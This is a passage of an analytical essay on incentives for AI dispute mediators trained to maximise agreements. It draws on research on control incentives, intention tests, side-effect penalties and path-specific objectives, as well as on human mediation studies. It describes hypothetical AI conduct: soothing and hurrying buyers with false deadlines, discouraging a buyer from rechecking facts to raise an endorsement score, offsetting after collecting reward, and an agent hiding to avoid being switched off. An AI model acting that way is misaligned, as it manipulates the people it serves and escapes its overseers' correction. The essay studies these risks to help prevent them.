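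Here S is the better policy, and we can take d to be silence. If we set the buyer's anger to what it would have been under silence but leave her haste as it is under S, the agreement rate falls from 65% to 53%, so there is an incentive to control her anger. If we instead set her regret to its level under silence, the agreement rate stays at 65% and the mediator's reward is unchanged. There is therefore no incentive to control regret, even though the mediator's choice of policy affects it a great deal.

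Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. A developer can therefore often rule out the incentive without knowing the numbers, because no choice of numbers can create it if there is no such path. If there is a path, some choice of numbers creates the incentive, though the developer's own numbers may not. The path must both reach the variable from the decision and continue to the utility. For example, a calm buyer at the start of the chat would help the mediator, but no arrow runs from the message back to the buyer's opening mood, so the mediator has no incentive to control it.

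Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system can gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The mediator gains from calming people's emotions instead, but the path in the diagram has the same shape.

### Intended means and uncounted harm

An incentive describes what optimal policies can gain, whereas intention concerns the reasons a system follows the policy it actually has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

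In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

We can apply the same test to the mediator that follows S, with T as the other action. If buyers under T were guaranteed to become just as calm and hurried as under S, T would produce 70 agreements, more than the 65 under S. The mediator would then have no reason to choose S, so it intended the calm and the haste. If buyers were instead guaranteed to regret T's agreements as often as S's, T would still produce 50 agreements, fewer than S, so the mediator did not intend the regret.

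T would reach 62 agreements with calm alone and 58 with haste alone, both short of 65. Ward and colleagues allow for this by letting an agent intend a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller part of the set would have been enough. They describe a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help, to have her friends think well of her and to get the tax deduction. She would keep the money if she could have only one of these. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which was not one of her reasons for giving.

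The term "instrumental side effect" is meant to describe this pattern. The change in the buyer's feelings is an intended means, and it brings regret, a harm the objective does not count.

Ward and colleagues show that intention and instrumental control incentives share the same graphical condition. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. No path leads from the buyer's regret to the reward, so the mediator cannot intend her regret, however often it causes it. That is hardly reassuring. Ward and colleagues note that there is also a wider notion of *indirect* intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Regret after 30% of agreements would probably not count even then. (If weakening someone's judgement is itself a harm, as some philosophers hold, then the mediator does intend that harm.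 The objective doesn't mention it, but it lies on the path to the reward.)

A mediator can intend to calm an angry buyer without manipulating her, for example by restating her complaint so that she can think about it. The test identifies which changes in people a system relies on, but the developer still has to judge whether each one is manipulative.

### Paying for agreements that last

The obvious fix is to reward only endorsed agreements. If we count an agreement as endorsed when the buyer does not regret it, T produces 47.5 endorsed agreements per 100 disputes (95% of 50) and S produces 45.5 (70% of 65), so T now ranks first. But the margin is small. S would rank first again if buyers regretted less than about 27% of its agreements, rather than 30%. At 25%, for example, it would produce 48.75 endorsed agreements.

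A developer might accept that result, since more people would end up with agreements they still wanted. But S would leave about 16 buyers in every 100 disputes with agreements they regretted, compared with 2.5 under T. Counting only endorsed agreements treats a regretted agreement as no worse than a failed negotiation, but it is worse for a buyer who has signed away a full refund.

The reward now depends on what the buyer says when the developer asks her about the agreement a month later. The path through her anger remains, because an agreement has to exist before she can endorse it. The diagram also has a new path, from the message through her later knowledge to the reward, because her answer depends on what she has learned since. In the case where the seller sent the wrong jersey, the mediator could raise its score by discouraging her from looking at the listing again. A developer can close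 off this path by showing her the listing and the claim rules before asking whether she still accepts the deal, as "endorsed" was partly meant to require.

### Penalties for disturbing things

Another approach keeps the reward for agreement but subtracts a penalty for changing the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define such a penalty using a *baseline*, which is the state to compare with the present one, and a *deviation measure*, which is the distance between the two states. At every step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation, where β is a weight chosen by the developer.

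Suppose the mediator is penalized for changes in the buyer's anger, and the baseline is her anger when the chat began. People often cool down by themselves, so the mediator would then be penalized for a change it had not caused. It could avoid the penalty by keeping her angry. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault *interference*. In one of their grid worlds, which are small simulated environments laid out in squares, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, some penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

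The baseline could instead be how angry she would have been with no mediator. The mediator is then penalized for as long as she is calmer than that, even after she has signed. Its best strategy would be to collect the reward for the agreement and then make her angry again. This is called *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with an agent that earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back so that it would break.

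*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The penalty applies once to each message that changes her anger, and the mediator gains nothing by undoing the change. Some messages take effect late, though. A false deadline mentioned on the third turn may make no difference until the ninth, so the penalty has to compare how the rest of the chat would go after the message with how it would go after silence.

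Even this baseline has a weakness when doing nothing is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash, spilling coffee on the seats anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it while driving. Similarly, in a dispute, if the buyer would storm off without a refund whenever the mediator fell silent, the penalty would not count the loss of her refund against a mediator that talked her out of it.

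As for the deviation measure, *relative reachability* is the average loss, over all possible states of the world, in how easily the agent can reach each one compared with the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues introduced it because simpler measures gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* uses a list of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, let Q_i(a) be how well the agent could do on it after action a, and let Q_i(∅) be how well it could do after doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

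R(a) − λ × (sum over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|) / scale

where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary goals. The goals need not have anything to do with what the designer cares about. In the grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated ones could be enough, apparently because an action that damages one goal tends to damage many others.

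*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends this kind of penalty to language-model agents, using scores from a group of overseers in place of the auxiliary goals.

No penalty of this sort makes T the single best policy. Signing an agreement closes off options, because the buyer can no longer claim a full refund, so suppose the mediator loses β points for every agreement that would not have happened without it. S then scores 65 − 20β, T scores 50 − 5β, and silence scores 45. S wins if β is less than 1, silence wins if β is more than 1, and all three tie if β is 1. Turner and colleagues found a similar threshold in their grid worlds. With λ above 1, the agent never finished by reaching its goal, because finishing also ended its chances of pursuing any auxiliary goal.

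The penalty fails on this example because it measures how much has changed, and signing a good deal closes off as many options as signing a bad one. A separate penalty on changes in anger could favour T, provided it lowered S's score by more than 15 points. But that penalty would be just as large for calming a buyer who had misread the listing and was about to refuse her best offer out of spite.

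The two measures also differ when the mediator makes a buyer easier to lead, which increases the number of outcomes it can reach. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalize this change. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, because Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage an agent from hiding to avoid being switched off, which would increase what it could achieve. Their measure would penalize the mediator for making the buyer more pliable, but it would also penalize making her more reasonable.

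### Effects on what people believe

How much a mediator can still achieve is a poor measure of how well the buyer is doing. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, point out that both of these approaches consider how actions affect the agent's own future abilities. Their paper is about *epistemic side effects*, which are changes in other people's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective doesn't mention. These can be false beliefs or ignorance, but even a true belief can do harm. For example, if a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob during a pandemic that the mall is open, he may go there and get infected.

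Their remedy is to reward the system for how well the person does afterwards. In their set-up, a robot acts first and a human follows. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to the return it expects the human to get, given the state of the world and what the human has been able to observe. A human with false beliefs will choose worse actions and get a lower return, so misleading her reduces the robot's extra reward.

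Klassen and colleagues tried this in a small simulated kitchen. In one test, a sign warned of a wet floor. Without the extra reward, the robot knocked the sign down when it took the shortest route, and the human then slipped and lost 10 points. With the extra reward, the robot went round the sign, losing 2 points. A robot that also took the human's return into account, but assumed that she could see everything, still knocked the sign down. In another test, the robot had used dishes and utensils from two cupboards. Without the extra reward, it put everything in the nearer one, and a human who looked only in the usual cupboard could never finish her task. With the extra reward, it gave up 4 points to return each item to its place.

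An AI mediator often leaves people in a similar position. Suppose the buyer could file a claim with the platform but doesn't know it, and the mediator doesn't tell her. She does worse, so the extra reward would penalize the omission. It would also penalize a false deadline that leads her into a bad deal. In the invented example, suppose the mediator loses w for each agreement that a buyer regrets. S then scores 65 − 19.5w and T scores 50 − 2.5w, so T wins if w is above about 0.88. This remedy can pick T, but only if the developer makes the penalty for a regretted agreement nearly as large as the reward for an agreement.

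The mediator would also need to know what the buyer wants and how she would act on different beliefs. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, which is feasible for an example with two cupboards but much harder for a dispute. They also considered only one human. In a dispute, the buyer may regret a concession that the seller is delighted to have received, so somebody must decide how to weigh her regret against the seller's satisfaction.

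Moreover, their method penalises a false belief only when it lowers the person's return. The mediator would receive no penalty for a false deadline that hurries the buyer into a deal that suits her, although this is still a process harm. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling people's beliefs explicitly, so that a system could be penalised for creating false ones regardless of the outcome. Part of this is fairly easy for a mediator, because the platform can check whether the seller really set a deadline.

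### Holding feelings fixed

All these remedies keep the path through the buyer's anger and try to make it less rewarding. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the path. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples are people's preferences and political beliefs. The buyer's anger seems to qualify. Nobody could specify in advance how angry she should be, since that depends on who is right about the jersey, and a mediator that tries to change her anger can easily harm her.

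They illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns it 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10 points.

A *path-specific objective* rewards the agent only for effects that do not run through the delicate part of the environment. In the simplest version, the designer calculates the reward as if the person were still standing on the path, whatever the agent does. Barging then gains nothing because the short way still counts as blocked, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to change it. Similarly, if the buyer calms down because her sister phones,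 the mediator can then propose a trade.

For the jersey dispute, the developer would hold anger and haste at the levels they would have had without the mediator. All of S's gain comes through anger and haste, so its score falls from 65 to the base rate of 45. T works through the buyer's understanding of the terms, so its score stays at 50. The objective now favours T, without the developer having to decide how angry anybody should be.

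The developer has to include every delicate variable, however. If the developer holds only anger fixed, S keeps the 8 agreements it gets from haste and scores 53, which beats T, so the system would hurry people again. In Farquhar and colleagues' view, choosing which variables to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

A third invented policy, R, shows what the method gives up. Under R, the mediator restates each complaint accurately but without the insults, then proposes trades. Its agreement rate is 60%, with 5% later regretted. Of its 15 extra agreements, 5 come from the trades and 10 from buyers who are calm enough to consider them.

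| Policy (invented numbers) | Agreements per 100 disputes | Agreements not regretted | Score with anger and haste held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: proposes trades | 50 | 47.5 | 50 |
| S: soothes and hurries | 65 | 45.5 | 45 |
| R: restates complaints, then proposes trades | 60 | 57 | 50 |

R is easily the best of the three for the parties, but the path-specific objective doesn't count its calming effect and so scores it the same as T. Training would therefore not favor R over T. In a real dispute, this leaves about one person in ten with a quarrel that an honest mediator could have helped to settle.

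As a partial solution, Farquhar and colleagues allow the designer to hold the delicate variable at the level that some trustworthy default policy would produce. The platform could require every session to begin with an accurate restatement of each complaint, and hold anger at the level it reaches afterward. With the same numbers, proposing trades then scores 60, and soothing and hurrying scores 55. The mediator still earns nothing for lowering anger further, but the parties benefit from the restatement because the platform requires it. This works only for kinds of calming that someone can specify beforehand.

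The score is also difficult to calculate. The developer must estimate whether the buyer would have signed if she had read the soothing message but stayed as angry as before. No experiment with real buyers can answer that directly. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, although a simulation or further assumptions can. Psychological states such as beliefs are also hard to observe.

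Everitt and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the original user, before any of the posts have affected her opinions. Similarly, a mediator's developer could train a model to predict from the buyer's first few messages whether she would accept given terms, and reward the mediator for proposing terms the model predicts she would accept. The prediction would have to exclude the effect of the mediator's own messages. But the buyer may be too furious at the start of the chat to accept even a good offer, so this version also undervalues calming her honestly.

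A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They therefore add a condition, *stability*, which means that influence the system exerts without any incentive is unlikely to do harm, though they admit that this is hard to prove. A mediator could easily fail this condition, since a model that has learned soothing phrases from human writing may keep using them when it has no incentive to, and some buyers may still drop a good complaint as a result.

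### From diagrams to trained models

The analysis so far describes the best policy for a given reward. A language model in training may never try that policy, or may have learned habits of honesty that outweigh a modest gain in agreements. The diagram is also an assumption. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the developer to know which variables affect which, that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that it works poorly when causal relationships change over time. They may well change during a quarrel, since soothing words that calm the buyer early on may infuriate her after the third insult.

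Ward and colleagues offer a way to test for intention by observing a system's behaviour. If the system changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed, it had been acting to cause that outcome. They tried this on GPT-4 with a handful of prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. By their definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user could say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

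The last of these results is the most relevant to mediation because it shows a model treating one change in a person as a step towards another. However, the researchers gave GPT-4 both the goal and the intermediate step, whereas a mediator trained on agreements would have to learn for itself that calm buyers are more likely to sign.

Researchers could apply the same test to the mediator by giving it two copies of a chat that differ only in a line where the buyer says she has calmed down and is happy to talk. If the mediator stops soothing her in that copy and turns to the terms, calming her was probably one of its aims. If it soothes her the same way in both copies, the soothing may be just a habit of style.

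One of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations shows how this test could mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More plausibly, the added line either revealed what the text was about or gave more weight to avoiding harm. A line about the buyer's mood could likewise affect the reply in other ways, for instance by making sympathy sound out of place. A developer would therefore need to test many variations of the chat before drawing a conclusion. Ward and colleagues also say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumptions behind their definition. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether models trained for agreement adopt something like S.

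## Evidence from human mediators and reconciliation programmes

Human mediators have worked under pressure to produce agreements for far longer than any AI system. *It ain't over 'til it's over*, a Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue paper on international peace processes, describes a common criticism that mediators concentrate on getting a deal and then leave others to carry it out. Such a mediator has much the same incentive as an AI system that is rewarded when an agreement is signed. We can't predict what a trained model will do from the record of these mediators, but that record is relevant to whether agreements reached under pressure last and what people may lose when someone calms them down.

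### Pressure and agreement in international crises

Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, used data on international crises from 1918 to 2001 to compare three styles of mediation, which they call facilitation, formulation and manipulation. Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, explain the differences. A facilitator keeps the parties talking and sharing information. A formulator proposes solutions or argues for one already on the table. A manipulator uses "carrots and sticks" to move the parties towards the position the mediator favours.

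"Manipulation" has a different meaning here than in earlier sections, and *leverage* is a clearer word for it. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) defines leverage as the extent to which a mediator uses rewards and punishments, stated or implied, to move negotiations forward. A government that promises aid to two armies if they stop fighting, and threatens sanctions if they don't, may be open about it, and both armies can reason well about the offer. Leverage can still wrong people, as a threat against the buyer's account would, but the wrong is closer to coercion than to trickery.

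Beardsley and colleagues looked at whether the parties signed a formal agreement, whether mediation helped to end the crisis, and whether tension fell afterwards. Leverage had the strongest effect on the first two outcomes, while facilitation contributed most to a lasting reduction in tension. Druckman and Waters add that, in these data, mediated crises did better than unmediated ones on all three measures.

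They explain the split by saying that pressure to sign is a poor way of finding out what each side can really accept. If the sales platform in the jersey dispute offers both parties a voucher for settling within the hour, they may well settle. But the seller will have had no reason to mention that he can't afford many more refunds, nor the buyer to explain that her nephew's birthday is on Saturday. A slower conversation might have brought out both facts and led to a replacement jersey by Friday.

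A mediator that points out a trade is using formulation, and the evidence on formulation casts some doubt on this option, which has seemed blameless so far. In the crisis data, formulation ranked second for agreement but did not reduce later tension. Druckman and Waters conclude that mediators should let the parties make the first proposals, so that they stay committed to the result. A finding about states on the edge of war may not hold for shoppers. Still, an AI mediator could ask each party which issue matters most to them, and propose a trade only if they don't notice it themselves.

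Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, combined historical data with experiments on human subjects. In the experiments, mediation led to more agreements, shorter crises and more satisfied parties, and mediators with leverage were more likely to get good results than those restricted to facilitation. Historical comparisons are less reliable here because powerful governments choose which crises to enter, a problem the experiments avoid. If governments use threats mainly in the worst crises, leverage will look less useful than it is, and if they wait until the parties are nearly ready to sign, it will look more useful. Rohner, reviewing research on mediation and peace agreements, concludes that a causal effect of mediation has been difficult to establish. But the experiments measured satisfaction at the end of a simulated crisis, which doesn't show whether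 real parties would keep to the terms for years.

### Whether the agreements last

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, argues that mediation can help in the short run but do harm in the long run. A mediator can create artificial incentives to sign an agreement. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, that agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached alone.

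In a later essay, Beardsley gives Rwanda as the worst case. Outside governments pressed hard for the 1993 Arusha Accords and promised a peacekeeping force. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and Hutu extremist militias, whom the mediators had deliberately excluded from the process, established their dominance. The genocide followed in 1994. Beardsley thinks humanitarian need did not justify the pressure, because the civil war before the Accords was much less dangerous to civilians than what came after. The genocide had many causes, so this one case cannot show that the pressure was decisive, but it does show that a signed agreement can leave people relying on protection they do not get.

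Beardsley also describes cases where mediators had too little leverage. Kofi Annan tried to secure a ceasefire in Syria with no credible threat behind him, and government forces went on attacking. In Bosnia, several gentle efforts failed before Richard Holbrooke's forceful diplomacy, backed by NATO bombing, produced the Dayton Accords. In 2013 Beardsley still saw a real risk of renewed conflict there, but thought the risk could well be worth taking to stop the killing. His example of success without leverage is the Aceh settlement in Indonesia. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, could neither reward nor punish anyone, but he helped the parties reach a deal in which a rebel movement became a legitimate political actor. However, the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already made both sides more willing to settle. Beardsley's rule of thumb is that mediators should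 keep leverage for stopping massive bloodshed that is under way or about to begin, which excludes everyday disputes such as a quarrel about a refund.

The statistical evidence for the long-run harm is in dispute. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reanalysed the published data on crises between states and found that leverage was associated with substantially more stability than no mediation, though the difference weakened and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without leverage seemed to make no difference to stability. In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley accepts that lighter mediation helps stability less than he had found, but maintains that nearly all his original implications still hold.

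Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A *hazard rate* is the rate at which agreements that are still standing break down. A *survival function* gives the share still standing at each date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 crises end under pressure and 100 end with no mediator:

| Year | Pressured: breakdown rate | Pressured: still standing | Unmediated: breakdown rate | Unmediated: still standing |
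|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 30% | 70 |
| 2 | 10% | 86 | 10% | 63 |
| 3 | 20% | 68 | 5% | 60 |
| 4 | 20% | 55 | 5% | 57 |

In the third year, the agreements reached under pressure are breaking down four times as fast as the others, yet more of them are still in force. A researcher who studies the breakdown rate will conclude that pressure causes trouble later, while one who counts surviving agreements will conclude that it led to three better years. Both are right about these numbers, and people living in a war zone might reasonably choose the three better years.

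Pressure from mediators produces more signed agreements, but its advantage seems to fade, and researchers still disagree about whether it leaves the parties worse off in the end. The fading matters most for anyone testing an AI mediator, because a survey after one month could come before that happens and find the pressured settlements holding up very well.

Peace Science Digest describes a study of civil wars from 1989 to 2006 that distinguishes a mediator's material power from their credibility. The study's hypothesis was that material power would bring early agreements and credibility would bring lasting ones, because a coerced agreement leaves the causes of the conflict untouched. That reasoning also applies to a buyer who accepts a voucher but still believes the seller cheated her. Eriksson (2019), in *Coercion and third-party mediation of identity-based conflict*, identifies the same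 tension in the mediation literature: mediators need a light touch if the parties are to regard the agreement as their own, but a heavier one to get them to a final agreement.

### What friendly contact can hide

Leverage changes what people stand to gain by signing an agreement, whereas an AI mediator that soothes a buyer changes how she sees the seller. The closest human evidence on this second kind of influence comes from programmes that try to reconcile groups. Many of these programmes bring members of opposing groups together and emphasise what they have in common, which usually improves their attitudes to each other.

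In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) suspected that friendly contact between groups could disadvantage the weaker one. They assigned participants to high-power or low-power groups, then brought the groups together to discuss either what they shared or how they differed. Members of the weaker groups who had discussed what they shared expected fairer treatment from the powerful group than those who had discussed differences. In a press release on the work, also titled *The Irony of Harmony*, the Association for Psychological Science expressed concern that friendly contact can make disadvantaged people less aware of inequalities in power and resources.

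Expecting fairness is no mistake if the other side is fair, but a pleasant conversation about shared interests is weak evidence of what someone will do with money or power. Suppose the AI mediator writes that the buyer and seller both love basketball and both want to move on, which may be true. The buyer warms to the seller, takes down her review first and trusts him to send the refund. If he pays, the mediator has spared them a longer quarrel. If he doesn't, she has given up her only means of pressing him, and checking the transcript for false statements would not reveal a problem.

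The experiment also suggests a way to test whether a mediator is misleading buyers. Just before the buyer signs, a developer could ask her what she expects the seller to do, then compare her answer with what he does. If soothing messages raise her expectations without improving his performance, they are misleading her, even if no single sentence is misleading. A mediator whose friendly tone made sellers behave better would pass this test.

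Asking people how warmly they feel would be a poor substitute for measuring what they do. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* starts from the observation that many people accept racial equality in principle but oppose the policies meant to bring it about. It reports a survey of 1,917 White and Black South Africans that examined whether contact between the groups narrows this gap. The developer of an AI mediator faces a smaller version of the gap, since a seller can come to like the buyer and still keep her money.

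These studies concern relations between groups, and a dispute over a jersey has no disadvantaged group in the same sense. Saguy and colleagues also created the groups in their experiment, so the participants brought no history of injustice between the groups to the conversation. The parallel is closest when one party regularly holds more power than the other, as an employer does over an employee or a large landlord over a tenant.

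Other research supports encouraging a friendlier mood. Hale and Gratch cite work by Carnevale and Isen, who found that negotiators in a good mood used fewer contentious tactics and reached better joint outcomes. They also cite a study by Brett and colleagues, who found that online disputes were less likely to be resolved when one party used negative emotion to attack the other's standing. This second finding supports removing insults, but it doesn't support removing the complaint itself.

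Showing anger can also help a person in ordinary bargaining by getting the other side to concede, but its effect in disputes is less predictable. Hale and Gratch report that Friedman and colleagues, who studied mediated disputes online, found that the reaction to anger depended heavily on how vulnerable the other party was. A seller who depends on good reviews may give way to a furious buyer where a large retailer would not. If so, a mediator that softens all the buyer's messages takes away some of her bargaining power, even if she doesn't lose sight of her complaint. Whether she should have that power is a separate question, since anger would help an unfounded complaint just as much.

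### What mediators say about anger and pressure

In 1991 Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, published *The Mediation Alternative*, a critique of compulsory mediation in family courts. In *Grillo's rigorous path to intentional, mindful mediation*, Tokarz describes the critique as influential at a time when American courts were expanding mediation, which supporters presented as an informal process, free of coercion, where people could be heard and make their own decisions.

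Grillo drew on the behavioural and social sciences and on women's accounts of their own experience. Pauli's *Trina Grillo* describes the dilemma Grillo identified for a woman whom the court forces to sit down with her opponent. If she is cooperative, responsible and calm, nobody hears how badly he treated her, but if she is bitter and raging, people hear only the rage.

Grillo's argument applies to any mediator who treats calm as good behaviour, even one who neither lies nor takes the man's side. Hale and Gratch's instructions to their human and AI mediators list hostile language and personal attacks among the reasons to step in. That rule is sensible, but if only one party has lost something, that party has more reason to shout and so may receive most of the interventions. A developer can check for this by counting how often the mediator corrects each side in disputes where the facts are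 known.

Compulsory mediation makes the problem worse, because someone who dislikes how the mediator treats her anger can't leave. Accounts like these can reveal a harm that settlement figures don't measure, though they can't show how common it is. Fanning cites a study of custody disputes in which 28% of a control group settled out of court. Parties in mediation settled more often, reached agreement in half the time and were more satisfied. But while most parents may be glad to avoid a trial, some may sign away a claim that a judge would have upheld.

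Many practising mediators seem to share part of Grillo's concern. Hale and Gratch report that most of the professional mediators surveyed by Douglas and Coburn promote the free expression of emotion. Hale and Gratch also quote Picard and Siltanen, for whom emotion leads to the values that the conflict threatens. On this view, the mediator should ask the buyer why the wrong jersey upset her so much. She might say that her nephew is in hospital and the seller called her a liar. Everyone would then know that an apology matters more to her than ten dollars off.

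A survey records only what mediators say they do, and a mediator who believes he welcomes anger may still change the subject whenever someone raises her voice. The result is still a useful standard for AI, because most of the mediators surveyed do not describe reducing anger as their aim, and a developer who measures success by how far anger falls is rewarding just that.

Mediators also argue about their own manipulation, in the ordinary sense of the word. The reading list for a US Courts programme on the subject includes Coben and Love's article "Trick or Treat? The Ethics of Mediator Manipulation" and an article by Hedeen on court mediation, whose title includes the claim that all mediations are voluntary but some are more voluntary than others. The profession's rule of self-determination has evidently not settled the argument, so we should expect less from any single line in an AI mediator's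 prompt that tells it to respect the parties' choices.

### What carries over to AI mediators

As *workplace mediation an undeveloped research area* (2026) notes, workplace mediators typically cannot impose an outcome and can only help the parties find one they accept. The owner of an AI mediator on a sales platform, however, may control the refund process, the reviews and both parties' accounts. If the mediator mentions that the platform "takes unresolved disputes into account", the buyer may hear a threat, even if nobody intended one. The crisis research is therefore relevant to a mediator owned by a powerful company, but much less relevant to one that two neighbours download for themselves.

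The evidence on broken agreements carries over less well. A peace treaty needs both sides to keep complying, so discontent eventually shows. Once the buyer has her partial refund and has removed her review, neither she nor the seller has any obligation left to break. She may regret the deal for years without leaving any trace in the platform's records. Parents who share custody, or colleagues who must keep working together, are closer to the treaty case, and a developer could learn something from how often the same dispute between them recurs.

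Beardsley observes that mediators without leverage often struggle to learn anything the parties don't already know, or to convey it credibly. An AI mediator that has asked each party privately about their priorities has less trouble with the first. It can find a trade that neither party could see, which gives it an honest way to be effective that many diplomats lack. It can also tell which concession each party would make most easily, which would help it decide where to apply pressure.

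A human mediator who tends to hurry people affects only his own cases, and another mediator may have the opposite habit. A single model can bring the same habit to every dispute on a platform. A bias against the angrier party that is too small to notice in one chat would then shift many settlements in the same direction. But the uniformity also makes the bias easier to find. Researchers can give a model the same dispute a thousand times, changing only who is angry. They couldn't test a human mediator this way, because he would notice the repetition.

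A model has no professional body overseeing it and no reputation to lose, so responsibility has to rest with the company that runs it. Druckman and Waters summarise a study by Leach and Sabatier of 76 watershed partnerships in California and Washington. Trust was higher where participants considered the process fair and legitimate, knew how the group would make decisions, and expected to work together for a long time. Strangers on a sales platform don't expect to work together for long, but the company could still start by publishing the rules its mediator follows and giving the parties someone to complain to.

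It could also calm people without using words to influence them. In another study that Druckman and Waters summarise, Pesendorfer and Koeszegi ran 100 simulated online negotiations between buyers and sellers who did not know each other. Half took place in live chat and half through messages spread over a longer period. The people in live chat expressed more positive and negative emotion, gave fewer thanks and apologies, competed harder, and were less satisfied with their results.

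Druckman and Waters think slower exchanges give people time to reflect and cool down. A platform could therefore let the buyer reply the next day, after she has looked at the listing again. The seller keeps the buyer's money in the meantime, and she may give up out of weariness. But a pause lets her decide for herself how angry she should be, and it removes the time pressure that a false deadline depends on.

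## Experiments with AI mediators in disputes

Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator on the jersey dispute with real people, recruiting 164 participants in the United States to play the seller in a chat with an angry buyer. Some chats had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator and some had none. The results provide some evidence on whether an AI mediator can calm people and help them settle, and less on whether it harms them.

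### The dispute as an experiment

The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit et al., 2025), which describes a collection of role-played disputes with 4,061 participants from over 75 countries. The two sides read different versions of events so that they will argue about the facts. Each participant's bonus depends on how many of their 100 points they win, which gives them a reason to state their real priorities. One participant valued keeping a bad review up because "He's a crook and will defraud others."

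About 18% of the KODIS disputes between two people ended without agreement, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of ordinary negotiations. Buyers usually began angrier than sellers. In the disputes that failed, sellers responded angrily and the buyers became angrier. In the disputes that ended in agreement, sellers mostly stayed calm and the buyers calmed down.

Because many human buyers never get angry, Hale and Gratch had the language model GPT-4o play every buyer, using the average buyer's priorities from KODIS. The buyer and seller took turns writing messages. After eight messages, either could propose final terms or walk away, and a seller whose dispute ended in a walkout got no bonus.

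Human and AI mediators had the same instructions and were to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible. Reasons to step in included hostility, deadlock, misunderstanding and unreasonable demands. The 50 human mediators were novices from the same recruitment website as the sellers. For the AI mediator, GPT-5-mini rated the need to intervene from one to ten after each message, and the larger GPT-5 wrote the intervention if the rating was above seven.

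Every mediator in the experiment could see how both sides had divided their points. In a real dispute, a mediator would have to ask, and each side might exaggerate its demands or worry that the mediator would pass on its answer. The experiment therefore shows what a mediator can do with information that is unusually hard to get.

### What happened to the anger

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotion in each message by dividing a total of 1 among six emotions and a neutral category. For example, it scored "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" as 0.9 anger and 0.1 neutral. Hale and Gratch added the scores for anger, fear and sadness to get a negative score, then compared the seller's messages just before and after each mediator message.

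This comparison alone would make any mediator look more effective than it is, because mediators tend to step in when people are angriest, and very angry people often cool down a little anyway. Hale and Gratch therefore had GPT-5-mini mark the points in the unmediated chats where it would have intervened, and made the same comparison there.

The negative score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 around the AI mediator's messages. It did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages or at the marked points, and the pattern differed between the three conditions (p = .01). Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 around the AI mediator's messages, but the evidence that it rose more than in the other conditions was weak (p = .11).

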